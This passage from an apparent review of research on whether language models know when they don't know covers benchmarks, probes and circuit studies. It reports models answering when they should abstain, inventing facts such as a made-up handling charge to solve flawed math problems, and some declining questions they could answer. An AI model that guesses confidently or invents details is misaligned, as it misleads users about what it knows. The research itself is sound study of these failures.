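One set in AbstentionBench, ALCUNA, does include invented things. It asks about the properties of real and fictional species and supplies facts about related species. Some questions can be answered from those facts, and the model should abstain on the rest. Much of the task is working out what the supplied facts imply, whereas a patient asked "What is a water-cove?" gets no such facts and has to rely on memory. ALCUNA is therefore weak evidence of how a model would respond to an invented name by itself, and a model's score on it is not comparable with the patients' scores on fake questions.

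### Telling a flawed question from a gap in knowledge

In AbstentionBench, whether a model should abstain depends on the question, not on what the model knows, so a model that says it does not know the answer to an answerable question counts as abstaining wrongly. To test whether models can recognise their own limits, Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026) distinguish two sources of uncertainty in *Beyond "I Don't Know"*. Data uncertainty means the question is ambiguous or incomplete, or has no single objective answer. Model uncertainty means the question has one right answer but the model cannot find it without help.

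The researchers gave 18 models more than 3,500 questions. A model could answer each question or reply "Data Uncertain" or "Model Uncertain". The answerable knowledge questions normally require a web search or a database, which the models did not have. Even the most accurate model, Google's Gemini 3 Flash, got only 32 per cent of them right, so every model faced many questions it should decline.

Each model received two scores from 0 to 100, one for each kind of uncertainty. The score for data uncertainty is high if the model labels most flawed questions as flawed and seldom gives that label to sound questions that it cannot answer. The score for model uncertainty is high if the model recognizes most of the sound questions that it cannot answer and seldom mistakes a flawed question for one of them. Both are F1 scores, calculated as 2*PR*/(*P* + *R*), where precision *P* is the share of a model's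 labels that are right and recall *R* is the share of relevant questions that it labels.

On the knowledge questions, all 18 models scored higher for data uncertainty than for model uncertainty. Gemini 3 Flash scored 72 for data uncertainty and 29 for model uncertainty, and an eight-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 70 and 4. Ren and colleagues conclude that models can recognise a flawed question but struggle to recognise when they are unable to answer.

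The first half of that conclusion is too generous. A model that replied "Data Uncertain" to every question would catch every flawed question, so its recall would be 1. The researchers weight the two groups of questions equally, so half its labels would be wrong and its precision would be 0.5. Its score would be 2 × 0.5 × 1/(0.5 + 1), or about 67 out of 100. The Qwen model's score of 70 is only slightly higher, and the highest score on these questions was GPT-4o's 78. A model that always replied "Model Uncertain" would also get 67 for model uncertainty, and only Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 beat that, with 67.4.

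Results on mathematics problems were less consistent. Six of the 18 models were better at stating that they could not solve a problem than at identifying missing information. Reasoning before answering again did harm, lowering the score for model uncertainty in all five Qwen models tested with and without it. The largest model's score fell from 85 to 0, although it solved slightly more problems. Ren and colleagues suggest that training in reasoning gives models a strong expectation that a solution exists. On the knowledge questions, however, reasoning raised this score in three of the five Qwen models, so it does not make models worse at acknowledging ignorance on every kind of task.

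### Counting right answers, wrong answers and abstentions

Jackson and colleagues at Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, tested ignorance of facts more directly. They wrote 6,000 difficult questions with short, definite answers, covering 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software. The models could not search for the answers, and the researchers told them to answer only if they were confident, because abstaining was better than being wrong.

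Another model sorted the replies into correct (*c*), partially correct (*p*), incorrect (*i*) and not attempted (*a*). For the heating value of coal coke, "25" is partially correct because the question asked for one decimal place. Three measures follow from the counts:

accuracy = *c*/(*c* + *p* + *i* + *a*)

hallucination rate = *i*/(*p* + *i* + *a*)

net score = 100 × (*c* − *i*)/(*c* + *p* + *i* + *a*)

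AI researchers usually call a false statement by a model a hallucination. The hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions that the model failed to answer correctly, not the share of all answers that are false. The net score, which the paper calls the Omniscience Index, subtracts as much for a wrong answer as it adds for a right one, so the best report criterion for it is 0.5.

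In November 2025, only three of 36 models had a net score above zero. A model that declined every question would have scored zero and come fourth. Despite the instructions, 35 of the models attempted at least 65 per cent of the questions, and the other attempted 42 per cent.

The next table adds later figures for Anthropic's Claude Fable models. Artificial Analysis (2026) published the figures for Fable 5 and 5.1 on 1 September. The figures for Fable 5.2, which Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced on 9 November, come from Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* as it stood in early December. The shares of wrong answers, and the hallucination rates of Opus 4.1 and Fable 5.2, are derived from the published measures.

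| Model | Date of figures | Right, % of all questions | Wrong, % of all questions | Hallucination rate, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | November 2025 | 16 | 22 | 26 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | November 2025 | 36 | 31 | 49 |
| Grok 4 | November 2025 | 39 | 39 | 64 |
| GPT-5 (high) | November 2025 | 39 | 49 | 81 |
| Claude Fable 5 | September 2026 | 65 | 22 | 64 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | September 2026 | 67 | 24 | 73 |
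| Claude Fable 5.2 | December 2026 | 79 | 12 | 57 |

Haiku 4.5 had far less factual knowledge than GPT-5 but gave fewer than half as many wrong answers, because it declined much more often. The ability to decline when appropriate is evidently separate from factual knowledge.

### Why accuracy and the hallucination rate can rise together

When a model guesses more, its right guesses raise its accuracy and its wrong guesses raise its hallucination rate. Fable 5.1 seems to have guessed more than Fable 5. Per 100 questions, it gave about 1.8 more right answers and about 1.8 more wrong ones, as would happen if it had attempted another 3.6 questions and got half of them right. The two models' net scores were level because the scoring rewards a right answer as much as it penalizes a wrong one.

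The rate can also rise when the number of false answers stays the same. Suppose a model answers 60 of 100 questions correctly and 20 wrongly, and declines 20. Its hallucination rate is 20/40, or 50 per cent. A new version is more useful because it has learned the answers to ten of the questions that the old one declined, and it otherwise behaves the same. It has 70 right answers, 20 wrong ones and ten abstentions, so its hallucination rate rises to 20/30, or 67 per cent.

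Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, released in the summer of 2026, also improved on the benchmark while hallucinating at a higher rate. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 costs well below Fable 5*, it scored seven points higher than its predecessor, but its hallucination rate rose by 14 points to 50 per cent. The article attributes the rise to the model answering more often when it was uncertain.

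The hallucination rate is still the better measure of whether a model abstains when it should. Between Opus 4.1 and Fable 5.2, wrong answers fell from 31 to 12 per cent of all questions, but the hallucination rate did not fall. Fable 5.2's was between 51 and 63 per cent, allowing for rounding. It gave fewer wrong answers because it answered more questions correctly. When it did not answer correctly, it still gave a wrong answer more than half the time instead of abstaining.

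The comparison is approximate because Artificial Analysis revised the benchmark in October 2026. The new version has 3,000 questions and leaves out those that had become too easy, so most models score lower on it. Some of the Fable models' replies also came from other Claude models, because Anthropic's software redirects requests it flags as risky. In tests of Fable 5 in June, Artificial Analysis (2026) found that about 8 per cent of tasks across all its benchmarks were redirected in this way.

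OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra seems to have guessed less than Fable 5.1. Before the October revision, Artificial Analysis gave it a net score of 44, against 43 for Fable 5.1, although its accuracy was at most 65 per cent. These figures imply a hallucination rate of at most 63 per cent, compared with 73 per cent for Fable 5.1.

Google's models changed far more. In November 2025, Gemini 3 Pro had the highest accuracy on the benchmark but a hallucination rate of 88 per cent, according to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*. Its successor, Gemini 3.1 Pro, had a rate 38 percentage points lower in early 2026, according to The Decoder's *Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview tops Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index*. By early December 2026, two versions of Gemini 4, Argon and Carbon, had a rate of 4 per cent. Large language models therefore do not have to guess often.

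### Abstaining too much

A model can also decline questions that it could have answered. This was rare in AbstentionBench, where most models were almost always right when they declined. But when Kumaran and colleagues allowed GPT-4o to decline, it withheld more than half of its right answers, so the same model can answer too readily in one test and decline too often in another.

A low hallucination rate can hide this error, because a model that declines every question has a rate of zero. Before the October revision, a tiny model, MiniCPM5-1B, had the lowest rate on the benchmark, 1 per cent. Among models that anyone can download, smaller ones generally know fewer of the answers. MiniCPM5-1B's rate was probably so low because it declined nearly every question, not because it could tell which answers it knew.

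The credit for a model that declines every question depends on the scoring. Its net score is zero, which was nearly enough for third place in November 2025 but is 67 points behind Fable 5.2. Artificial Analysis' overall ranking of models weights accuracy on this benchmark at 10 per cent and avoidance of hallucination at 5 per cent, according to the company's *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. A model that declined everything would therefore get a third of the credit available for this benchmark. With the same weights, Fable 5 would have beaten Fable 5.1, although their net scores were equal.

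Gemini 4 Carbon is harder to judge than MiniCPM5-1B. Its net score was not among the top three in December, so it was no higher than 64. Given its hallucination rate of 4 per cent, it answered at most about two thirds of the questions correctly, compared with 79 per cent for Fable 5.2. It gave a partial answer or none to at least roughly a third of the questions.

Carbon may have lacked those answers and detected that it lacked them, or its report criterion may have been so high that it also withheld many right answers. The benchmark cannot distinguish between these explanations because it has only a free round. Adding a forced round, as Koriat and Goldsmith did, would make this possible.

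## Do language models carry an internal signal that they do not know?

Most of the language models that researchers have examined carry an internal signal that they do not know an answer. When a model is wrong, it has usually assigned less probability to its words than when it is right, it tends to give different answers if asked again, and its internal activity often differs. Using such a signal to decide whether the model should answer can remove many errors, but it largely misses those the model makes with high confidence. Also, some of what looks like a model's knowledge of itself is actually information about the question.

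Benchmarks such as AA-Omniscience record only final replies. Researchers can look for the signal more directly if they can read a model's probabilities or internal activity, or ask it the same question many times.

### The probability of the answer's words

The simplest signal is a by-product of writing the answer, since a model computes a probability for every token it adds. Asaria, Salomone and Gandhi (2026), in *Can a Model Catch Its Own Hallucinations for Free?*, averaged the logarithms of these probabilities:

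*s* = (log *p*₁ + log *p*₂ + … + log *p*ₘ) / *m*

Here *m* is the number of tokens in the answer, and each *p* is the probability of one token given the question and the tokens before it. If a three-token answer has probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.3, their product is 0.216, the cube root of that is 0.6, and *s* is the logarithm of 0.6. Averaging stops long answers from scoring low just because they are long.

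Six models from two families answered 700 short factual questions, and a separate model judged the answers. The signal's AUROC was 0.78, 0.82 and 0.86 for Llama models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters, and 0.76, 0.78 and 0.73 for Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters. Even the smallest model had a useful signal, and a larger model did not always have a better one.

Answer probability also reflects uncertainty about wording. A model asked for the capital of France may split its probability between "Paris" and "It's Paris" even when it is certain of the fact. A stock phrase gets a high probability whether or not the model knows the answer. Kazei (2026), in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, found that Qwen3-1.7B assigned high probabilities to its fluent, assertive refusals. Its right answers had a typical token probability of about 0.90, compared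 with 0.86 for all its other replies, and the two groups overlapped heavily.

### Agreement among repeated answers

Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, dealt with the problem of wording by comparing meanings. They had a model answer the same question ten times, drawing its tokens at random according to their probabilities. A program then put two answers in the same group if each implied the other. The spread of the answers over the groups is the semantic entropy:

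*H* = −Σ *P*(group) × log *P*(group)

In the simplest version, *P* is the share of the answers in a group. With ten answers, *H* is 0 if they all mean the same thing, 1.03 if they fall into groups of five, three and two, and 2.30 if they all differ in meaning.

STARD10 is a protein that carries lipids. When the researchers asked Llama 2 Chat 70B what STARD10 does, the model described a different function each time, including regulating cell division and regulating lipid metabolism. Each reply would have sounded authoritative on its own, but the replies differed in meaning, so their entropy was high. When asked which country has fado as its national music, the model answered Portugal every time, so the entropy was low.

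Semantic entropy, which groups answers by meaning, had an average AUROC of 0.79 across 30 combinations of models and question sets, compared with 0.69 for entropy that treated every wording as a different answer. The grouping can still be wrong. When the model sometimes dated the launch of a television service to 1998 and sometimes to 1 October 1998, the program counted these as two meanings and wrongly flagged the answer as a confabulation.

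Farquhar and colleagues use "confabulation" for answers that are wrong and arbitrary, meaning that another random draw might have produced a different answer. Neurologists use the word more broadly. The patient who insisted for weeks that he was a spy was confabulating in the neurologists' sense, but his story was too consistent to meet Farquhar and colleagues' definition. Semantic entropy could not have detected such a consistent error.

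### The model's own estimate

Another approach is to ask the model. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, gave a model a question and an answer it had produced earlier, and asked whether the answer was true or false. They used the probability it assigned to "True", which they called P(True), as an estimate of how likely the answer was to be correct. They tested Anthropic models with up to 52 billion parameters, nearly all of them trained only to predict text. Larger models were better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Their estimates were well calibrated when the prompt included worked examples, and less so without them. Showing a model several of its other answers to the same question also helped, perhaps because disagreement among them is informative, as it is in semantic entropy.

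Kadavath's group also trained models to estimate, before answering, the probability that they would answer correctly, which the group called P(IK), for "I know". This estimate rose when the prompt included a document containing the answer, and it changed appropriately when mathematics problems came with good or misleading hints. Models trained on trivia questions could still partly distinguish the arithmetic and programming problems they could solve from those they could not, but their estimates on these problems were poorly calibrated.

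These models are old, but newer ones do not seem to have a much better signal without special training. Li, Shung and Stadie (2026), in *Each Insufficient in Its Own Way*, gave models medical cases and multi-step questions with varying amounts of evidence removed. Each model had to choose between answering and seeking more information, and the researchers recorded the probability it assigned to answering. They also asked the model to state its confidence as a percentage. The table gives the AUROC of both measures for two of the models.

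| Questions | Kimi K2.6, probability | Kimi K2.6, stated | Qwen3.8-27B, probability | Qwen3.8-27B, stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital cases | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Medical exam cases | 0.71 | 0.65 | 0.74 | 0.77 |
| Multi-step questions | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.68 |

The stated percentages were often a little worse than the probabilities. These models could express most of what their probabilities showed, at least when asked for a number.

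### Probes of internal activity

For every token a model processes, each of its layers computes a long list of numbers called a hidden state. To build a probe, researchers collect hidden states from cases where they know the outcome. Then they fit a weight to each number so that the weighted sum is high for one outcome and low for the other, and test the weights on new cases.

Slobodkin, Goldman and colleagues (2023), in *The Curious Case of Hallucinatory (Un)answerability*, trained a probe to detect whether a passage contained the answer to a question. They used 400 answerable and 400 unanswerable questions, and took the hidden state of the first token of the model's reply. The probe could separate the two kinds of question even when the model had gone on to answer an unanswerable one. The models' lower-ranked alternatives often included a reply that the question could not be answered.

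The most persuasive evidence in that study came not from a probe but from adding an instruction to the prompt on what to do if a question was unanswerable. On three sets of questions, the instruction raised the scores of Flan-T5, a Google model, at identifying the unanswerable ones from 37, 6 and 8 out of 100 to 92, 86 and 75. The instruction did not reveal which passages lacked the answer, so the model must have been able to detect most of them already. However, its scores on answerable questions fell by about 8 per cent on average. The result also concerns facts missing from a passage, and detecting those is different from detecting gaps in one's own memory.

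In *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024) studied answers that models gave from memory and found that a probe's performance depends on which token's hidden state it reads. If a model writes "The capital of Connecticut is Hartford, an iconic city", the most informative hidden state is the one at "Hartford". The table gives the AUROC of several signals for two models on trivia questions from TriviaQA.

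| Signal | Mistral 7B Instruct | Llama 3 8B Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest score among the key answer tokens | 0.75 | 0.79 |
| Model's own estimate, P(True) | 0.74 | 0.73 |
| Probe at the end of the question | 0.76 | 0.77 |
| Probe at the end of the reply | 0.71 | 0.81 |
| Probe at the key answer tokens | 0.85 | 0.83 |

The probe at the end of the question is somewhat like a feeling of knowing, and the probe at "Hartford" is more like a feeling of rightness. For Llama 3, reading the internal activity added little to what the output showed (0.83 against 0.79).

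### What an AUROC is worth

The practical value of an AUROC of 0.858 depends on how many right answers one is willing to lose. Llama 3.1 8B, the best of the six models that Asaria and colleagues tested, got 44.5 per cent of its answers wrong. Suppose that the confidence values of its right and wrong answers follow two bell curves of equal width. The distance between their centres, in standard deviations, is then √2 × Φ⁻¹(AUROC), where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a position on the standard bell curve. For an AUROC of 0.858, the distance is 1.52.

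A report criterion halfway between the centres removes 78 per cent of the errors and 22 per cent of the right answers. A stricter criterion removes 95 per cent of the errors but also 55 per cent of the right answers. The table compares this model with Qwen3-8B, whose AUROC was 0.725.

| Model and criterion | Right answers given | Wrong answers given | Share of given answers that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
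| Llama 3.1 8B, none | 555 | 445 | 56% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, halfway | 430 | 100 | 81% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, strict | 249 | 22 | 92% |
| Qwen3-8B, none | 421 | 579 | 42% |
| Qwen3-8B, halfway | 279 | 195 | 59% |
| Qwen3-8B, strict | 89 | 29 | 75% |

With the weaker signal, the strict criterion keeps 89 of the model's 421 right answers, and a quarter of its remaining answers are still wrong. The bell curves are probably somewhat optimistic. When Asaria's group fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B to decline whenever its confidence had been low, it answered 38 per cent of the questions and got 16 per cent of those wrong, compared with the roughly 12 per cent that the bell curves predict.

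Someone also has to choose the criterion, usually by testing it on questions with known answers. Dong and Shinnou (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees*, point out that a low error rate in such a test does not guarantee a low error rate on new questions. One of their remedies is to add a margin of √(ln(1/γ)/(2*n*)) to the observed error rate, which gives an upper limit on the true error rate. Here *n* is the number of answers given and γ is the accepted risk that the limit is too low.

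Llama's halfway criterion gave 100 errors in 530 answers, an observed error rate of 19 per cent. With γ at 0.05, the margin is 5 percentage points, so the true error rate is probably no higher than 24 per cent. Trying 20 criteria and keeping the best means dividing γ by 20, which raises the limit to 26 per cent. The guarantee does not apply if the new questions are of a different kind from those in the trial.

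### Errors made with high confidence

No criterion can catch a wrong answer given with as much confidence as a right one. In the study by Asaria and colleagues, 36 per cent of all questions received wrong answers that were too confident for the signal to flag. That share depends on the criterion. After fine-tuning with much stricter criteria, the six models answered only 2 to 7 per cent of all questions wrongly, but they attempted only 8 to 38 per cent.

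Orgad and colleagues had models answer each trivia question 30 times and sorted the questions by the pattern of answers. They then trained probes to recognise each pattern from a single reply. The probes recognised when a model gave more than ten different answers with an AUROC of 0.84 to 0.90, but the AUROC was only 0.59 to 0.67 when it gave the same wrong answer at least half the time. Semantic entropy is also low for these questions, because the answers agree.

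Kazei asked Qwen3-1.7B who won the Academy Award for Best Actor at the 1968 ceremony, and the model confidently named someone other than Rod Steiger, the actual winner. The Haifa students had the same difficulty with the capital of Australia. The internal warning signal is mostly missing for errors like these.

However, some repeated errors can be detected from the model's internal activity. Orgad's group used a probe to choose among the model's 30 answers to each question. This raised accuracy by 30 to 40 percentage points on some groups of questions where the model usually gave one particular wrong answer but gave the right one at least once. The internal activity could thus favour the right answer even when the model usually gave a wrong one, but the probe could help only because the right answer was among the 30.

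### Surprise without expressed doubt

Chat models are trained in how to talk to people, so it is hard to tell whether their expressions of doubt come from that training or from learning to predict text. Chen, Lian and colleagues (2026), in *Internal Knowledge Without External Expression*, avoided this problem by training a model with 318 million parameters only on Classical Chinese, the literary language of imperial China. They measured how poorly the model predicted a text by its perplexity, which is 1 divided by the probability it typically gave each token, so a perplexity of 50 means a typical probability of one in 50.

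The model read the openings of 92 real historical events, 92 invented ones and 92 that added a fictional detail to a real event. In one mixed case, the poet Su Shi passes the imperial examination, as he did in 1057, and presents the art of flying. The model's average perplexity was 31 for real events, 75 for invented ones and 133 for mixed ones. If the values were normally distributed, the difference between real and invented events would correspond to an AUROC of about 0.77, similar to that of answer probability in chat models.

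The model's replies did not reflect this surprise. Chen's group found phrases of doubt in 3.5 per cent of replies to unfamiliar questions and 8.3 per cent of replies to familiar ones. The reversal probably comes from court etiquette. In the old texts, ministers say "this foolish minister does not know" and then give a detailed, confident answer. The model had learned this formula with the rest of the style. The researchers regard the reversal as only suggestive because it rests on seven snapshots of a single training run.

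They repeated the tests on four English GPT-2 models and three Japanese ones, also trained only on text. Six of the eight models, all but the two smallest Japanese ones, assigned lower probability to invented history. No model's output expressed significantly more doubt when the questions were unfamiliar. Given the start of a sentence about the population of Mars, the largest GPT-2 model completed it with a figure of 6.6 billion.

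The gap between surprise and expressed doubt looks real, but the evidence for it is less direct than it appears. For the English and Japanese models, the researchers measured surprise on one set of prompts and doubt on another, and they used only ten questions to test the Japanese models for doubt. Searching for set phrases also misses other ways of hedging. The surprise may also reflect how familiar the phrases are as much as knowledge of history. The complete openings describing real events almost never appeared in the training text, but the phrase for one general's march from Longxi appeared 40 times, and the phrase for an invented campaign against the Arab Empire never appeared.

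Chen and colleagues conclude that models must be explicitly trained to express ignorance. This may be true of doubt expressed without prompting, but Kadavath's models had also been trained only to predict text, and the large ones gave well-calibrated true-or-false judgements after a few examples in the prompt. Learning to predict text can evidently produce both the signal and the ability to report it. The small models' training texts seldom connected the two, so the models had little from which to learn the connection.

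### Does a readable signal belong to the model?

A probe can succeed even if the model has no internal signal that it does not know. The researchers trained the probe using the right answers, so it may have learned to use any information that correlates with errors. Question difficulty is the most obvious candidate. A probe that detects obscure topics will predict many errors, just as a teacher can guess which exam questions a class will fail without knowing any of the pupils.

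Kadavath and colleagues raised this objection to their own P(IK) and tested it with two models of similar ability trained on different texts. Each model's P(IK) was somewhat better at predicting that model's success than the other model's success. Part of the signal was therefore specific to the model, but the small difference suggests that much of it reflected the general difficulty of the questions.

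Kazei compared a probe with classifiers given only information about the question, including its wording, its subject and how hard a person had expected it to be. On 784 questions, the probe's predictions of whether Qwen3-1.7B would be right were only 2.4 percentage points more accurate than those of the best such classifier. On obscure questions alone, they were 2.5 points less accurate. For Llama 3.2 3B, tested on two other sets of questions, the probe was ahead by 21 to 25 points. So the evidence for an internal signal depends on the model, and a probe's high score is weak evidence without this comparison.

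Names can mislead a probe in the same way. In *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* (2026), one task depended on whether the item in the question existed in a particular database. For a Qwen model, the item's identity alone gave an AUROC of 0.98. Adding hidden states to the other signals raised the AUROC by less than 0.005 on that task, and by 0.03 to 0.06 on multiple-choice questions.

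The familiarity of a name can still help indicate whether a model knows the answer. Models have internal features that respond to familiar names, and people rely on familiarity too, as Reder and Ritter found with arithmetic. A model's signal can be real even if it consists largely of familiarity, but it will fail where human feelings of knowing fail, on unknown facts about well-known names.

*Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) studies models that reuse the same layers several times. When the researchers compared different questions, hidden states from early in the reasoning added little to a measure of difficulty. But those hidden states could still be used to tell a right answer from a wrong one to the same question. Difficulty can't explain this result, because the question is equally hard both times.

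Even then, the probe may only be detecting features of the answer's text. Wrong answers may be longer, vaguer or less typical, which a reader could see without looking inside the model. *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026) describes a classifier that used ten features of the visible text and did at least as well as probes of hidden states. To exclude such cues, the researchers showed a model a description of an ant's moves on a grid and a proposed final position that gave no hint of whether it was right. On short paths, a probe had an AUROC of 0.70 and a measure based on the model's output had 0.59, so the model had computed something that its output did not fully show. On paths too long for the model to follow, the figures were 0.58 and 0.54, because the model had computed little for a probe to detect.

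Finally, the information may be present but have no influence on the reply. Kazei tested a related case by changing the hidden state just before the first token of the answer, pushing it in the direction that distinguished refusals from false answers. In Qwen3-1.7B, this made nearly all replies to the affected questions begin like refusals, but only about a third of them ended as refusals. Forcing the opening words without changing the hidden state worked equally well. Pushing it the other way turned most refusals into false answers and left correct answers intact. The direction affects behaviour, but it seems to control how a reply begins more than it reflects what information the model has.

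### Transfer between subjects and into conversations

A general signal of ignorance should work on any subject. Orgad and colleagues trained probes on each of ten tasks and tested them on the others. Most did better than chance, but they rarely did better than a method that uses the probabilities the model gave to the words of its answer, which needs no training. The probes transferred best between tasks that call for similar skills, such as two sets of factual questions.

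Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026) report a possible reason in *Correctness Is a Direction*. They computed the average difference between the hidden states of right and wrong answers separately for school science, biology and questions that invite popular misconceptions. In two of three small models, these differences were almost perpendicular to one another, so a probe for one subject would carry almost no information about another. The group has since retitled the paper *Do Hidden States Know More Than the Model Says? Mostly Not*, which suggests a more sceptical view of such signals. Llama 3.2 3B is again an exception. Its probe kept 81 per cent of its advantage when Kazei moved the probe between three sets of factual questions.

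Missing information may be easier to recognise across subjects than missing knowledge. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (Kamiński, Galyukshev and colleagues, 2026) tested six models with eight to 31 billion parameters. The questions included mathematics problems that lacked a quantity, questions about a passage that lacked the answer, and questions that nobody can settle, such as whether people invented mathematics or discovered it. The researchers had two sets of each kind and trained a probe on one set at a time.

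The probes transferred between the two mathematics sets with an AUROC of 0.77 to 0.97, and between the two sets with passages with an AUROC of 0.77 to 0.90. Transfer between mathematics and passages ranged from good to worse than chance, depending on the model and the layer. A probe trained on a set of questions that nobody can settle was nearly perfect on that set but scored only 0.46 to 0.57 on one of the mathematics sets.

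That last result might mean that models represent "nobody knows" separately from "something is missing", but the researchers leave this open. A classifier that only counted words scored 0.94 on the questions nobody can settle, because the answerable questions in those sets came from other sources and had a different style. And when the researchers removed the part of the hidden state that word counts could predict, transfer to mathematics improved clearly in three of the six models.

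The probes failed in conversations. Kamiński's group wrote 423 dialogues in which a user reveals the requirements of a task one message at a time, and tested whether a probe could detect when the model had enough information to start. In three of the four models tested, probes trained on single questions had AUROCs of 0.20 to 0.55 in the middle and later layers, where they normally work best. A value below 0.5 means the probe tended to rank the cases in the wrong order. The probe would have classified the information as complete too early in 74 to 98 per cent of the conversations, typically by one or two messages.

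New probes trained on the conversations themselves scored about 0.93. Each message's position in the conversation scored about the same, because later messages are more likely to complete the task. When the researchers compared only messages at the same position, the probes scored 0.76 to 0.86. A word-counting classifier that used only the user's messages scored 0.79, about the same as the probes' average.

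## Why do models answer when the signal says they do not know?

Models answer despite an internal signal of ignorance when other internal activity pushes more strongly towards an answer. Sometimes the signal itself is wrong, for example when a model recognises a person's name but lacks the requested fact. Training explains much of the push towards answering. Models learn from text in which people seldom write down what they do not know, and developers then compare them mainly on tests that do not penalise wrong guesses.

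### A default that familiar names switch off

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Anthropic, 2025) examines what determines whether Anthropic's model Claude 3.5 Haiku answers a question. The researchers broke the model's internal activity into features, which are patterns that each respond to something recognisable, such as sport or an unfamiliar name. They then traced how these features strengthened or weakened one another as the model produced its next token.

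Without the usual chat format, the model completed "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" with "Pickleball". It had no information about anyone of that name, but a sentence that starts like this usually ends with a sport. When a user asked in a chat which sport Michael Batkin plays, the model apologised and said it could not find a definitive record of him.

Two groups of features influenced that reply in opposite directions. Features related to sport promoted naming a sport, while a group the researchers labelled "can't answer" promoted the apology and had the stronger effect. The features that activate the "can't answer" group are active in almost any conversation between a user and the assistant, so the model seems to decline by default. Anthropic called this default counter-intuitive in a summary for general readers. Features for unfamiliar names activate the "can't answer" group further.

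The model can still answer that Michael Jordan plays basketball. His name activates "known answer" features, and these suppress the "can't answer" group.

To test this explanation, the researchers changed the features' activity directly. Strengthening the "known answer" features during the question about Batkin made the model name a seemingly random sport, such as chess. Weakening them during the question about Jordan sometimes made it reply with a word such as "Underspecified". Contrary to expectation, strengthening the unfamiliar-name features did not make the model decline the question about Jordan. The changes also had to be large compared with the features' normal activity, which suggests that the researchers had found only part of the mechanism.

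The same mechanism can produce a false answer without interference. When a user asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper in his field that he did not write. It declined to answer the same question about a less well-known researcher, Josh Batson. Karpathy's name activated several "known answer" features, though more weakly than Jordan's, and they suppressed the "can't answer" group. When the researchers weakened these features enough, the model declined to name a paper by Karpathy too.

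### Name recognition in Gemma and Llama

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (*Do I Know This Entity?*, 2024) had already found similar features in the 2- and 9-billion-parameter versions of Google's Gemma 2 and in Llama 3.1 8B. They asked the models for facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs. A name counted as known if the model got at least two facts right, and as unknown if it got them all wrong. Some features responded almost exclusively to known names and others almost exclusively to unknown ones, whether the name belonged to a player, film, city or song. One unknown-name feature in the smaller Gemma model responded to "Michael Joordan" and to a film called "20 Angry Men".

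The researchers found these features in the base models, which had only learned to predict text, and then tested them in the chat versions with 100 questions about unknown names. Strengthening the unknown-name feature made the smaller Gemma model decline to answer nearly all the questions, and removing the feature's influence made it decline far fewer than usual. The effects were weaker in the two larger models. Learning to predict text therefore seems to produce the ability to recognise names, and chat training then connects that ability to declining to answer.

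The unknown-name feature also affects recall. Some parts of the model, called attention heads, retrieve facts about a name and carry them to the place where the answer begins. When Ferrando and colleagues strengthened the feature, these heads gave less weight to the name, even if the model had learned it well.

The smaller Gemma model had the feature but was still not good at reporting its ignorance. When asked whether it was sure it knew a particular player or film, it leaned towards "yes" even for unknown names.

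Not all models decline by default. *The Model Knows Your Project, Not You* (2026) tested a range of models with questions about people, many of them little known. Some models often declined, while others always wrote a confident-looking biography.

### When the push to abstain is too weak

Recognising a name is only one way to detect that an answer is unavailable. In *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied ten models with 3 to 14 billion parameters from five families, using questions that nobody can answer and questions whose accompanying text lacked the answer. Just before a model wrote the first token of its reply, they took the highest score of any token that would begin an answer and subtracted the highest score of any token that would begin an abstention. A positive difference means the model leans towards answering, and the sign matched what the model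 then did 97.6 per cent of the time.

The researchers then adjusted the models' components to find those that influenced this difference, typically about 5 per cent of the total. Components that favoured answering tended to act in earlier layers. Most of the influence towards abstaining came from the last fifth of the layers, and for about 30 per cent of the unanswerable questions it was too weak to reverse the preference for answering.

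Nguyen and colleagues' figures only partly support their description of this as a failure of control and not of knowledge. The models also leaned towards abstaining on 32 per cent of the answerable questions, so the push to abstain was too strong about as often as it was too weak. When the researchers amplified it moderately, the share of unanswerable questions that the models answered fell by ten percentage points, but needless abstentions rose by almost as much.

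A small classifier that read each component's contribution separately judged 81 per cent of the questions correctly, compared with 69 per cent for the models' own preferences. The components therefore held information that the models did not fully use. But most of the improvement came from fewer needless abstentions, which fell from 32 to 13 per cent. These figures imply that the classifier would still have let the models answer about 25 per cent of the unanswerable questions. At that setting, better use of the information would have prevented only a minority of the false answers.

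### Reasoning models that notice a flaw

AbstentionBench found that two reasoning models abstained less than the models they were made from, even though reasoning at length before replying gives a model more time to notice that a question has no answer. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* examined how five reasoning models, with 7 to 14 billion parameters, work through unsolvable mathematics problems. Other researchers had made the problems unsolvable, for instance by deleting a quantity or adding an impossible condition. The prompt told the models not to make extra assumptions and to reply "I don't know" if a problem lacked information.

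In a problem about the saving on an appliance bought through a television advertisement, one model made up a $9.99 handling charge and answered "6". But in many failures, the model did not finish reasoning. In the main test, the DeepSeek R1 model based on Llama declined to answer 17 per cent of the flawed problems and invented what it needed to answer another 28 per cent. On the other 55 per cent, it was still reasoning when it reached the limit of 10,000 tokens. Models in this state sometimes kept returning to the same missing detail.

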